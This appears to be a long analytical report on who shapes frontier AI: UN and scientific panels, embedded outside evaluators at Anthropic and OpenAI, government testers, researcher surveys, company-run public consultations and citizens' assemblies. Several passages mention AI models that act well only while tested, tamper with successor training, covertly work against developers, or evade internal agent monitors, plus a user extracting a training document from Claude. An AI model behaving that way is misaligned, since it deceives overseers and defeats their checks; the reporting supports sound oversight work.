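The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General proposed them after an open call, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026, with the United States voting against. The panel's *Preliminary Report*, published on 1 July, covers seven fields, including human rights, child safety and the economy. Its main warning is that current safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities.

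The panel timed the report for a meeting of governments in Geneva five days later, and its next report will inform a second meeting in New York in May 2027. Those governments may discuss the findings, but neither they nor any developer has to respond to them. The same is true of the Bengio report. Both reports can influence what officials believe, but it is hard to trace any company's decision to either.

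An annual report is also slow for this subject. Both panels say that by the time evidence of a danger is clear, it may be too late to act. The UN panel plans shorter briefs on fast-moving issues, which should help, but its members will still depend on what companies choose to publish.

### Why evaluators want to see more than the finished model

Outside evaluators work from a company's own systems and records. Until recently, developers mostly invited them to test a finished model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, because that problem arose much earlier in development. A misaligned model might do its worst damage inside the company, such as by tampering with the training of its successor. The danger also depends on the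 company's monitors and procedures, which a test of the model alone doesn't cover. A model that recognises a test may also behave well until the test ends.

Evaluators would have more evidence if they could follow a model through training. Adam Gleave, who runs the research organisation FAR.AI, wants to compare saved versions of a model to find out when a worrying behaviour first appeared, and to inspect the training tasks that may have rewarded it. Alexander Meinke of Apollo Research says companies should be able to answer, for example, whether a model ever tried to undermine its own alignment training. At present, he says, the public has to trust companies to check this carefully and report it truthfully. Both men spoke to TechCrunch, and their interviews appear in Ukrainian in *Anthropic та OpenAI хочуть впровадити оцінювачів безпеки* (Сизов, 2026).

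Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had already allowed more than final tests. They let METR examine their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

### The September pledges

In September 2026, Dario Amodei promised outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access to Anthropic, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, and Sam Altman matched the promise for OpenAI. Neither company had worked out the terms, and outsiders and OpenAI soon tried to influence them. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) describes a letter, backed by Geoffrey Hinton, that set conditions for the companies to meet. OpenAI published its own principles for assessors, which include allowing time to fix a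 problem before anyone publishes it, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*.

Anthropic acted first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, that a METR team had begun work with employee-like access. The team's six members use company equipment and internal tools in Anthropic's offices. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) explains that they can publish their conclusions without a company veto. Anthropic can still require them to remove some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

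The loss of Anthropic's veto was a real change. For METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed another part of the company's safety case in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. The older terms of that review allowed Anthropic to block it entirely. Anthropic removed nothing, but readers couldn't know whether it would have left a damning review intact.

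Anthropic says evaluators should be independent and should not own shares in the company they assess. The evaluators it chose include METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and Accenture, a consultancy that formed a partnership with Anthropic in December 2025 to help businesses adopt Claude. Accenture may do careful work, but its independence is open to question because it earns money when clients trust the product it is evaluating.

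OpenAI announced its arrangements a month later in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose four organisations and gave each a defined task.

| Assessor | What it examines | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |
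| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December, with no published results on internal-only models |

These terms give assessors much less access than an employee has, as Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* acknowledges. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. She values interviews because staff "tell you what you're missing". If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.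 This would probably discourage an employee with something awkward to report.

Publication is similarly restricted. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo Research can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal, so readers at least know that something is missing. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats this right to explain the limits of its work as essential.

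OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also has good reason to be careful about security. METR had two security incidents in 2026, one involving a stolen key to public models, though it believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. Those incidents justify vetting staff and locking down computers more than they justify limiting whom an assessor may talk to. Mowshowitz seems right that the pilot is welcome and may well satisfy the White House Accord, but does not fulfil Altman's pledge.

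### Judging a company by its own thresholds

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, is the best test so far of what deeper access can achieve. It examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, the process that had worried the employees who signed July's appeal. METR freely published its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

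In the *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR's evaluators agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic had reached a different view, so the public probably would not have learned of that possibility from the company.

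*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore 2026), an essay by Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, argues that evaluators engaged by a company to judge it against its own thresholds cannot reassure a rival company, let alone a rival government. In this case, METR went beyond Anthropic's thresholds and gave its own opinion of the risk. But Anthropic removed the evidence so that rivals couldn't use it, which means they must take METR's word, and a Chinese official has little reason to do that.

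Who chooses the evaluator can matter as much as who sets the threshold. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were much less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories they audited then polluted less.

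Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, so it avoids one of the pressures that Gujarat's auditors faced. METR has raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, according to METR's *Updates*, so it doesn't need developers' fees either. Both still need a developer's permission for access, which gives them a reason to be tactful if they want to be invited back. OpenAI approves Transluce's staff, rules on its requests for more access, and has yet to settle the terms of a fuller assessment planned for early 2027.

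Gujarat's auditors also reported to a regulator that could punish a factory. Transluce's complete findings will go to the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee, which can halt a release. Most outside assessors don't report to a body with that kind of power, though the committee is still part of OpenAI's governance.

Evaluators have nonetheless affected what companies do. A METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several ways for an agent to avoid it. When they began, OpenAI was not monitoring reinforcement learning runs at all. By October it was monitoring every such run for models at least as capable as Astra. The Hugging Face break-in had also given OpenAI reasons to act, so the testers probably deserve only part of the credit. Their findings also concerned a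 safeguard that OpenAI wanted to work, and that is easier to change than a release date.

### Government testers

Government institutes also depend on companies for access, but officials can pressure companies in ways a non-profit can't. In summer 2026, OpenAI at first limited GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" because the US government wanted time to assess the model's capabilities. OpenAI released it publicly on 9 July. Hiscott and colleagues compare this with an earlier directive to Anthropic to restrict access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, over fears about their use in cyberattacks. Officials later lifted those restrictions.

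Government assessment has therefore changed who could use a model and when, while the scientific panels can't show a comparable effect. But *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reported in August that the White House had decided not to publish its framework for evaluating frontier AI. Some secrecy about the tests is sensible, because a developer could train a model to pass a published test. It is harder to see why the public shouldn't know what level of danger would lead officials to object.

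Britain's AI Security Institute has skilled testers but little power over American companies, and its access to their models can also depend on the US government. *Britain's AI testers return as calls for oversight widen* (Linford, 2026) reports that the US government had asked American developers to withhold new models from the institute, and dropped the request in October. Such a request could prevent British experts from testing a model that millions of British people would soon use, even if its developer were willing to share it.

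### What AI researchers think

Panels and evaluators involve at most a few hundred experts. Surveys reach thousands, but their results depend heavily on the question. In Katja Grace's 2023 survey, one group of respondents gave a median estimate of 5% for the probability that AI causes human extinction or a similar loss of power. Another group, asked for the probability that this happens because people can't control AI, gave a median of 10%. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause such an outcome, so the second probability can't be higher than the first. The answers are better evidence that many researchers take the danger seriously than of how large it is.

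In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) object to the whole approach because they think it treats researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future and hides how uncertain and varied their opinions are. In summer 2024, their team at University College London emailed 99,516 randomly selected researchers who had recently published AI papers, and analysed 4,260 completed surveys. Their reported response rate of 7.6% includes everyone who started the survey, but the completed surveys came from about 4.3% of those invited. Of these respondents, 77% worked in universities or research organisations, so the results are weak evidence of what staff at frontier developers think.

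The survey included an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3% named existential risk. The most common answer was malicious use (11%), followed by misuse (10%) and misinformation (9%). O'Donovan and colleagues see this as evidence that extinction is too prominent in public debate.

The survey shows that extinction is not most researchers' main worry. This is consistent with Grace's result, because a researcher who sees a 5% chance of extinction may still worry more about fraud that is happening now. Another 4% named alignment and control, which overlaps with existential risk. The researchers also answered two years before the break-ins of 2026.

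Among the experts, 87% thought that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, compared with 57% of the general population in a British survey. But both groups chose disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime as their top three harms. An expert panel and a public panel might therefore agree on what to guard against but disagree about how much harm to accept.

*Visions, values, voices* (2025), the team's first report on the same survey, found that researchers want the public involved "downstream", once the technology exists, and not "upstream", when people decide what to build. Researchers also tended to hold a "deficit model" of the public, the belief that people worry about a technology because they don't understand it. If such researchers gained more influence over frontier AI, they might well limit the public's say to how models behave, as the companies mostly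 do already.

### Wider control or a larger circle of insiders

An evaluator who works inside a developer learns things that the public can't, and signs an agreement not to repeat many of them. To an ordinary citizen, this person may seem much like another employee whose word has to be taken on trust. Evaluators can also have business ties to the developers they assess. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion before choosing it as an assessor. OpenAI's terms for the pilot include disclosure of conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, which can limit such conflicts but not remove them.

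A company's choice of experts also affects which opinions it hears. In the University College London survey, researchers were more likely to favour fast development if they thought artificial general intelligence (AI about as capable as people at most intellectual work) was inevitable, according to Tech Brew (2025). A company that recruited its advisers from that group could get independent advice that mostly supported what it already wanted to do.

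Experts can still give other people more control by giving them information they can act on. NPR reports that METR's November findings prompted calls for new regulation of AI systems that build their own successors. Legislators can use such findings without seeing the redacted evidence, if they trust the evaluator and know what was left out.

The 524 machine-learning researchers who answered a survey for *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) placed high trust in international and scientific organisations to shape AI in the public interest, but only moderate trust in most Western technology companies. Several evaluators told TechCrunch that they wanted the law to secure their access, because otherwise they couldn't be sure of being watchdogs rather than suppliers working on the companies' terms.

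A law could let a public agency choose the evaluators, set the thresholds and require developers to respond to the evaluators' findings. Under such a law, the agency would have had to rule on whether Anthropic's July models had crossed the early-warning line, and defend its ruling in public. Under the present arrangement, METR could publish its doubts, but the decision about how to respond was Anthropic's.

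## Public input run by AI companies

AI companies ask outside experts whether their models are dangerous, but they mostly ask the general public how a chatbot should behave, for example which requests it should refuse and whether it should take sides in a political argument. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have all run programmes to collect the public's views. In one of them, Anthropic trained a model on the public's answers, so it is possible to measure how much they changed the model.

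### A thousand Americans write rules for a chatbot

In 2023 Anthropic was training its model Claude with a constitution, a set of written principles that its employees had compiled partly from documents such as the United Nations' Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a non-profit that develops ways for large groups to make decisions about technology, ran an experiment to see what would happen if the public chose the principles instead. CIP liked Anthropic's training method because people outside the company can read the principles and argue about them.

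For *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Liao and colleagues used a survey company to recruit 1,002 adults who resembled the American population in age, gender, income and region. They could not balance the sample by race because the company's data did not allow it. They accepted only people who had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because participants in unfiltered pilot runs had submitted confused or irrelevant statements.

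The researchers didn't expect this filter to bias the sample much, since 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT. But many people who have heard of a product never discuss it at home, so the sample probably had too few people with little interest in AI, even though AI will affect them too.

Participants then used Polis, an open-source website where people agree with, disagree with or pass on short statements. They can also add statements for others to vote on, but they don't talk to each other. The researchers supplied 21 statements as examples, seven of them taken from ideas in Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants had to vote on 30 statements before adding their own, which reduced repetition. They wrote 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

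CIP alone moderated the statements, using criteria it had agreed with Anthropic. It removed hateful, nonsensical, repetitive and irrelevant statements, which left 275, about a quarter of the original number. Some of the rejected statements were real proposals, including one that the AI should report illegal activity. The researchers ruled it out because a new constitution could not give a chatbot the means to report anything. An AI agent that can send email has those means, so the proposal would be harder to dismiss now.

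### How Polis measures agreement

The researchers selected statements using a score called group-aware consensus, which favors statements supported by people who usually disagree with each other. If they had kept the statements with the most votes, a large group could have outvoted a smaller one on everything.

Polis draws a map on which participants with similar votes are close together, then treats the clusters as opinion groups. In this experiment it found two. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* explains how to score a statement using these groups. The method adds 1 to the number of people in each group who agreed and 2 to the number who voted, then divides the first figure by the second. The statement's score is the product of the results for all the groups.

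The added numbers stop a few votes from counting for too much. If only one member of a group has voted on a statement, and that member agreed with it, the group's result is 2/3 instead of 1. If nobody in the group has voted, the result is 1/2.

Suppose there are two groups of 100 people, and everyone votes on two statements.

| | Agree in group A | Agree in group B | Agree in total | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
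| Statement 1 | 95 | 30 | 125 | 96/102 × 31/102 ≈ 0.29 |
| Statement 2 | 60 | 60 | 120 | 61/102 × 61/102 ≈ 0.36 |

Fewer people agree with statement 2, but it scores higher because it has majority support in both groups.

Neither statement would have entered the public constitution, which required a score of about 0.723. No group's result can be higher than 1, so with two groups a statement needed at least about 72% support in each, or about 85% in each if support was equal. This was a much stricter test than a simple majority, though *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process involved a kind of majority rule.

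The objection is stronger for minorities who don't form a voting bloc. If blind people made up 2% of each opinion group and everyone else rejected a rule blind people needed, the rule would fail just as badly as in an ordinary vote. Most participants did support making AI accessible to people with disabilities, but the formula could not have protected this minority if the majority had opposed it.

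The score also depends on how the software groups people. If it divided the 200 people in the example into four groups of 50, with 30 people in each agreeing with statement 2, the same votes would give a score of (31/52)^4, or about 0.13, instead of 0.36.

A high threshold also removes the questions that divide people. Participants disagreed about whether an AI should put the common good above individual rights or the other way round, and neither statement met the threshold. The model still has to handle conversations in which these values conflict, but the public constitution gives it no guidance on them.

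### From votes to a trained model

The researchers chose the threshold of 0.723, without input from the participants, to make the public constitution about as long as Anthropic's. They counted 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's version and kept the public's highest-scoring statements until they had the same number. A longer constitution might have included more of the participants' ideas, but the researchers feared that a very different document would not work with Anthropic's training method.

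They then merged similar statements. For example, three statements against racism, sexism and discrimination became one principle. This stopped an idea from gaining weight just because several people had written it down, but it also hid how many people had proposed it. *Collective Constitutional AI*, Anthropic's own account of the experiment, says the team was unsure whether merging was the right choice.

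Finally, staff turned each statement into an instruction. For example, "AI should be respectful" became an instruction to choose the most respectful response. In this kind of training, a model produces two answers to a prompt, and a grading model picks the one that better fits a principle. Repeating this many times makes the model more likely to give the preferred kind of answer.

Anthropic trained two small models this way, one on the public constitution and one on the company's, and kept everything else the same, including the prompts. The company later said that using the same prompts was probably a mistake, because some of the public's principles may have had little to do with them. For example, a principle about disability can't affect training much if few prompts involve disability. The experiment may therefore understate the effect the public constitution could have had.

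### What difference the public made

About half the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped. The public's version emphasized objectivity and accessibility more, and it more often described what a model should do than what it should avoid.

| Test | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Language understanding, correct answers | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics, correct answers | 85.6% | 85.2% |
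| Helpfulness, Elo rating | 6 ± 9.1 | 8 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness, Elo rating | 0 ± 8.9 | 22 ± 8.9 |

The Elo ratings come from people who talked to two models at once and chose the answer they preferred. A 22-point gap means they would judge Anthropic's version more harmless about 53% of the time. The company's 2023 account reported no significant difference in harmlessness, but Huang and colleagues found that this gap was just large enough to be statistically significant.

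The public model showed less bias than the other model in all nine categories of a social bias test, including disability and physical appearance, though Anthropic described the improvement as small. The test asks questions without giving enough information to answer them and checks whether the model relies on stereotypes. When asked in conversation whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained the evidence that it was real, while the other model declined to answer.

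These results show that changing the constitution changed the model. They don't show whether the model followed the principles participants had chosen, because nobody tested it against each one. *C3AI* (2025), a study of how to write and evaluate model constitutions, noted that how closely a model follows any particular principle was still an open question.

The public model never became a product, but when Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had added a principle on respect for disability rights, taken from this research, to Claude's constitution. The company chose which of the public's ideas to adopt, and it could have adopted none. This is one of the few cases in which a change to a leading model can be traced to a request from ordinary people.

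### OpenAI's grants

OpenAI began by funding outside teams to run experiments in democratic decision-making about AI. In May 2023 its non-profit offered ten grants of $100,000 each. According to OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023), each team had to involve at least 500 people and publish its methods. The suggested questions included when a chatbot may give medical advice and how an image generator should respond to a request for a picture of "a CEO". OpenAI stated from the start that the answers would not bind it.

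Nearly 1,000 teams from 113 countries applied for OpenAI's grants for democratic input to AI. *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) reports that many of the chosen teams found that public opinion changed often, sometimes from one day to the next. Some also found that people they recruited online were more optimistic about AI. A company that consults an online panel only once could therefore get an answer that is soon outdated and too favourable to AI.

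One team, Collective Dialogues, looked for rules that people across the political spectrum would accept. Its American participants produced guidelines, including some on vaccine information, that each had more than 72% support among Democrats, independents and Republicans. But every session included a few people who thought it wrong to stop a chatbot from answering certain questions at all, and the majority outvoted them. Participants became more likely to think the public could help guide AI.

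OpenAI did not attribute any change in ChatGPT to the grants, but it set up a team called Collective Alignment to build public input into its work. Hélène Landemore, who advised the grant programme, has since proposed a much larger public consultation through chatbots.

### Public input on OpenAI's Model Spec

The new team worked on the Model Spec, a public document that describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave. Early pilots with about 1,000 people informed some of the changes OpenAI announced in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025). A fuller exercise followed that August.

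For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries judged how a model should respond to difficult requests. About a third lived in the United States, and all of them could read English. They did not read the Model Spec. Each person saw between 5 and 20 prompts, ranked four answers to each and explained the ranking. OpenAI then had one of its own models rank the same answers according to the Model Spec and compared its rankings with the participants'.

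People and the model agreed about 80% of the time. They disagreed mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% figure is weaker evidence of public approval than it looks. If it measures how often both ranked a pair of answers in the same order, random guessing would produce 50% agreement. OpenAI had also trained its model on data about human preferences, so the model may have agreed with people partly because it had learned what they like, regardless of what the Model Spec required.

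Researchers and an AI system turned the disagreements into proposed amendments, which OpenAI's staff reviewed. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), OpenAI clarified that its models may write political content for a broad or unspecified audience. Many participants also wanted the models to write more political content tailored to particular people, but OpenAI refused because someone could use it to target individual voters on a huge scale. Participants also supported allowing erotica for consenting adults, but OpenAI put off that decision.

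OpenAI had a good reason to reject participants' view on political targeting. A person who ranks four answers to one prompt sees a single persuasive letter and can't see what happens when a campaign sends ten million different ones. But this is also a fault in the exercise, because OpenAI could have explained the danger and asked people to rank the answers again. It also never showed participants the final proposals, so it doesn't know whether they would have recognised their own views in them.

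The company also warned that public input was less likely to change rules higher in the Model Spec's hierarchy. The rules that users cannot override include those meant to prevent models from contributing to catastrophic harm. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that any employee can propose a change, and that staff from across the company approve the final text. Public input is one source of ideas, along with problems that employees notice and the needs of new products.

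### Meta's Community Forums

Meta's Community Forums give participants more time to think. Meta runs them with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, led by James Fishkin, who also helped organise the 2019 gathering of voters near Dallas. Participants answer a survey, read balanced briefing material, discuss it in small groups online, question experts, and answer the survey again. This lets the organisers measure how opinions change when people learn more, which neither Polis nor OpenAI's ranking exercise could do.

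In an early forum in 2022, more than 6,000 people in 32 countries gave their views on bullying in virtual reality. In October 2023, 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed AI chatbots, including where a chatbot should get its information and how much it should resemble a person. Most were willing to let chatbots behave like people and use past conversations to improve their answers, as long as users knew. In a 2024 forum, participants from India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey discussed AI agents, which act on a user's behalf.

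Meta said that the forums would inform its work, but it did not commit to following them, and it is hard to trace any particular product decision to their results. The conditions in answers like these are also easy for a company to meet. For example, Meta could use either a prominent warning or a sentence in its terms of service to meet the condition that users should know about the use of past conversations, and participants did not get to choose between the two.

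### Interviews with nearly 81,000 users

Over one week in December 2025, Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude account to an interview conducted by a version of Claude. According to Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, 80,508 people in 159 countries took part, in 70 languages. The interviewer asked what people would want AI to do for them if they could wave a magic wand, whether AI had already moved them towards that, and how its development might go against what they valued. It adapted its follow-up questions to each person's answers, and Claude then sorted the transcripts into categories.

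The most common hope, held by 18.8% of interviewees, was to do better and more meaningful work. Some people who first talked about productivity revealed, after a few more questions, that they wanted more time with their families. The most common worry was unreliable AI (26.7%), followed by jobs and the economy (22.3%) and a loss of human autonomy (21.9%). Existential risk came up in 6.7% of interviews, and 11.7% of people complained that AI was too restricted.

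Interviews let people raise things the company had not thought to ask about, but interviewing more people does not make the group more representative. Everyone interviewed had chosen to use Claude and then to be interviewed by it, and it asked about hopes before worries. In a separate survey of nearly 52,000 Americans at about the same time, Anthropic (2026) found that 54% of people who used AI at work every day worried about job losses, compared with 70% of those who didn't use AI at all. Interviewing only users is therefore likely to make the public seem less worried than it is.

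Anthropic said that the interviews inform how it builds Claude, but it did not name a specific change to the model. It also planned a further study of Claude's effects on people's wellbeing. A company could say much the same about interviewing customers to improve any product, which would not usually be called democratic.

### How Anthropic wrote its 2026 constitution

On 21 January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude, using a very different process from the one in the 2023 experiment. No representative group of the public took part in writing it. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) names five Anthropic employees as authors, along with "several Claude models" and many other contributors.

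Part of the constitution leaked before Anthropic published it. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new constitution*, recounts how Richard Weiss, a user of the newly released Claude Opus 4.5, got the model to reproduce a long document about its own values in late 2025. Amanda Askell, one of the constitution's lead authors, confirmed that Anthropic had used the document in training. Outsiders were therefore reading the rules for a model already on the market. Willison also notes that the published version acknowledges 15 outside reviewers by name, two of them Catholic clergy.

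The new constitution explains Anthropic's reasoning at length, which would be hard to do with 95 short ideas that a crowd had voted on. A few authors can also make a document consistent and deal with conflicts between principles, which Huang and colleagues admit they left to the model. But a public panel could still have influence by deciding the disputed questions, such as when Claude should refuse a legal request, and leaving the drafting to Anthropic.

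Anthropic has since sought more outside opinions. In May 2026 it described talks with people from religious and philosophical traditions, and said these talks might inform the constitution, the values it trains into Claude and the behaviour it tests. An essay from the Cosmos Institute reports that the company has held more than a dozen such meetings, including one at its San Francisco headquarters with about 15 Christian leaders. The participants there discussed whether a model threatened with shutdown is more like a tool or a creature facing death. Scientific American's *The pope is warning about AI* says that until recently developers had little outside input of any kind into the values they give their models.

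These meetings bring in knowledge that engineers may lack, since religious traditions have long experience of forming character. But Anthropic chooses the guests, and a theologian from Notre Dame has no mandate to speak for other Catholics or for everyone who uses Claude. The meetings are consultations with experts in ethics and, like METR's visits, do not involve the wider public.

Mowshowitz argues in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* that it is far too early for Anthropic to make the constitution hard to amend, because circumstances will change and the public debate has barely begun. He is probably right, but Anthropic need not be the only one that can amend it. For instance, the company could let a public panel propose amendments each year and commit to answering every one.

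### How much power the companies gave up

None of these programmes reached L2 on the Democracy Levels scale, where the public's decision takes effect by default. Ovadya and colleagues placed Anthropic's 2023 experiment at about L1. OpenAI's Model Spec work and Meta's forums also belong there, because the companies chose the questions and could ignore the answers. OpenAI's grants tested methods and were not tied to a decision. The 81,000 interviews are better described as user research, because participants made no collective decision. The January constitution was at L0.

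Of these programmes, Meta's gave participants the best chance to learn and deliberate, but there is little sign that their input changed anything. OpenAI's participants never spoke to each other, but their rankings led to a change in the rules.

OpenAI could have reached L2 with fairly small changes. It would have had to show participants the proposed amendments, let them vote, and promise to adopt any that passed a stated threshold unless its staff could show that the amendment would create a serious risk. Under that rule, OpenAI might well still have refused to allow tailored political content. It would have had more difficulty justifying its use of unfinished research as a reason to postpone a decision on erotica, at least without giving a date.

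### Asked about behaviour, not about whether to build

The most serious criticism of these programmes is that they let the public discuss how a chatbot behaves while the companies decide how powerful to make it. OpenAI limited its 2023 grants to model behaviour, although the same announcement called for strong public oversight of the most powerful systems and of decisions to deploy them. Huang and colleagues warn that their own method does not cover governance decisions and could do harm by distracting people from the need for public input on them.

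Anthropic commissioned a YouGov survey that asked Americans what should happen to make sure that AI serves humanity's interests. Slowing AI development for safety was among the top three choices of 27% of respondents. More chose holding companies legally liable for harm (47%) and putting safety before growth (44%). The survey gave respondents no power over Anthropic's decisions, and the company did not say that it would change the pace of its own development in response.

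OpenAI had a practical reason to start with behaviour, since a company can give two versions of a chatbot to different users and compare the results. It can't both train a dangerous model and pause its training to see which works better. Behaviour also raises thousands of small questions that no legislature will settle, such as how a chatbot should describe a disputed public figure. OpenAI presented its grants as an addition to government regulation, not a replacement.

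Another argument is that companies need to learn how to consult the public before they let it decide anything important. Anthropic's early mistakes support this. It used the wrong prompts, and its first attempts at training produced models that answered "hey" by apologising for their harmful behaviour. It is better to discover such problems in a research model than in a rule for stopping the development of superintelligence. When VentureBeat asked in 2024 whether OpenAI's programme was more than public relations, a company could fairly answer that it was still experimenting.

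That answer has become less convincing, because three years after the first experiments, developers have used public input to adjust a few rules for how models behave, and none has let a public process decide when to release a model or how fast to build the next one. The same tools could handle those questions. Polis participants could vote on whether a developer should delay a model until an outside evaluator agrees that its safeguards work, and the results would show which conditions people with different opinions accept.

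Many people might still object to a company running the process. In Anthropic's own survey, only 15% of Americans trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution the survey listed.

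## Citizens' assemblies chosen by lottery

A government, a university or a charity could run a consultation if people distrust one run by an AI company. A citizens' assembly is the most developed way to do this. It usually has about 50 to 150 members, according to the Institute for Government, a British think tank. DemocracyNext, a group that promotes assemblies, reports that the OECD had counted almost 600 of them by November 2021, on subjects from drug policy to abortion. Belgium, Switzerland and the United Kingdom have since held assemblies on AI.

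### From the invitation to the official reply

Organisers normally start an assembly by sending letters to thousands of randomly chosen people. The list of addresses they use can introduce bias. For its 2024 panel on AI, Belgium used a commercial database of three million residents, about a quarter of the population, so most residents had no chance of receiving a letter. In 2018 the organisers of Ireland's Citizens' Assembly discovered that a recruiter had filled seven places through personal contacts.

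Most people who get an invitation letter ignore it. Those who volunteer tend to have more education and more interest in the subject, so the organisers hold a second lottery among the volunteers and give better odds to people from underrepresented groups. This can correct an imbalance in age, sex or education, but not in anything the organisers didn't measure. If people who find AI boring ignore the letter, an assembly with the right mix of ages and incomes will still be unusually interested in AI.

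Small groups can also leave out a minority by chance. If a minority makes up 2% of the population, a random group of 40 has about a 45% chance of including nobody from it (0.98^40 ≈ 0.45). For a group of 150, the chance falls to about 5%.

The members then read briefing papers, listen to experts and question them. They can question only the experts who are invited, so they might challenge a company's engineer without ever hearing from a critic. Organisers can reduce this problem by letting members request speakers, or by having people with opposing views check the programme.

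Most of the discussion takes place in small groups, where a facilitator tries to stop confident members from talking over shy ones. Whoever turns each conversation into a draft proposal may unintentionally weaken or sharpen a point. The whole assembly then amends the drafts and votes. If 45% of the population would support a ban on some use of AI after hearing the evidence, a random group of 40 would still have about a 21% chance of producing a majority for the ban, and a group of 150 about a 9% chance. A narrow vote is therefore weak evidence of what the wider population would have decided.

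Whoever commissioned an assembly has to respond to its proposals. President Emmanuel Macron promised that the proposals of France's 150-member Citizens' Convention on Climate would go "without filter" to parliament, a referendum or the officials who write regulations. He later rejected some proposals, and his government weakened others. In 2021 the members rated the government's response 3.3 out of 10. A government can make such a promise more credible if, before the assembly meets, it sets a date for its reply and limits its grounds for refusal.

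### Belgium's panel in 2024

Belgium held the rotating presidency of the Council of the European Union in early 2024, and its foreign ministry organised a panel on the future of AI in Europe. According to the presidency's report, *A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU*, the organisers invited 16,200 people, received 1,170 applications and chose 60. They sent half the letters to people in less favourable social and economic circumstances, who volunteer less often, and aimed to give a third of the places to people aged 16 to 25.

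Members received €320 for six days, along with meals, childcare and a hotel room if they lived far away. All 60 came to the first weekend, and only three dropped out later. Even so, about 47% had been through higher education, against a target of 41%.

The panel began with demonstrations of 15 uses of AI in fields such as health, defence and job placement. The organisers didn't want to steer members' concerns with an opening lecture, so they took the themes from members' questions. But the demonstrations may have influenced those questions, because people who spend an afternoon watching useful products will probably think of AI mainly as a useful product with some side effects. The oversight committee included a Microsoft employee, and two other Microsoft employees were among the speakers and experts the organisers consulted.

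Members approved nine messages almost unanimously. They wanted AI to help workers without replacing them, and several European companies to grow so that Europe would depend less on foreign developers. They thought a few companies had too much power over the direction of AI, but admitted they had not reached a full view and proposed a separate panel on the subject. One of their most specific demands was for the EU's AI Act to treat deepfakes (realistic fake images and recordings) as high-risk.

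That demand came too late, and deepfakes stayed out of the high-risk category. Negotiators had agreed the main terms of the Act before the panel first met, and the European Parliament approved it between the panel's first and second weekends. National governments gave final approval on 21 May, four days before the panel's closing event.

The organisers had also suggested that members describe how AI might develop rather than recommend what the EU should do, because detailed recommendations could soon become outdated. A general vision stays relevant longer, but a government can more easily welcome it and then do nothing. Members seem to have anticipated this, since they asked decision-makers to follow up on their work.

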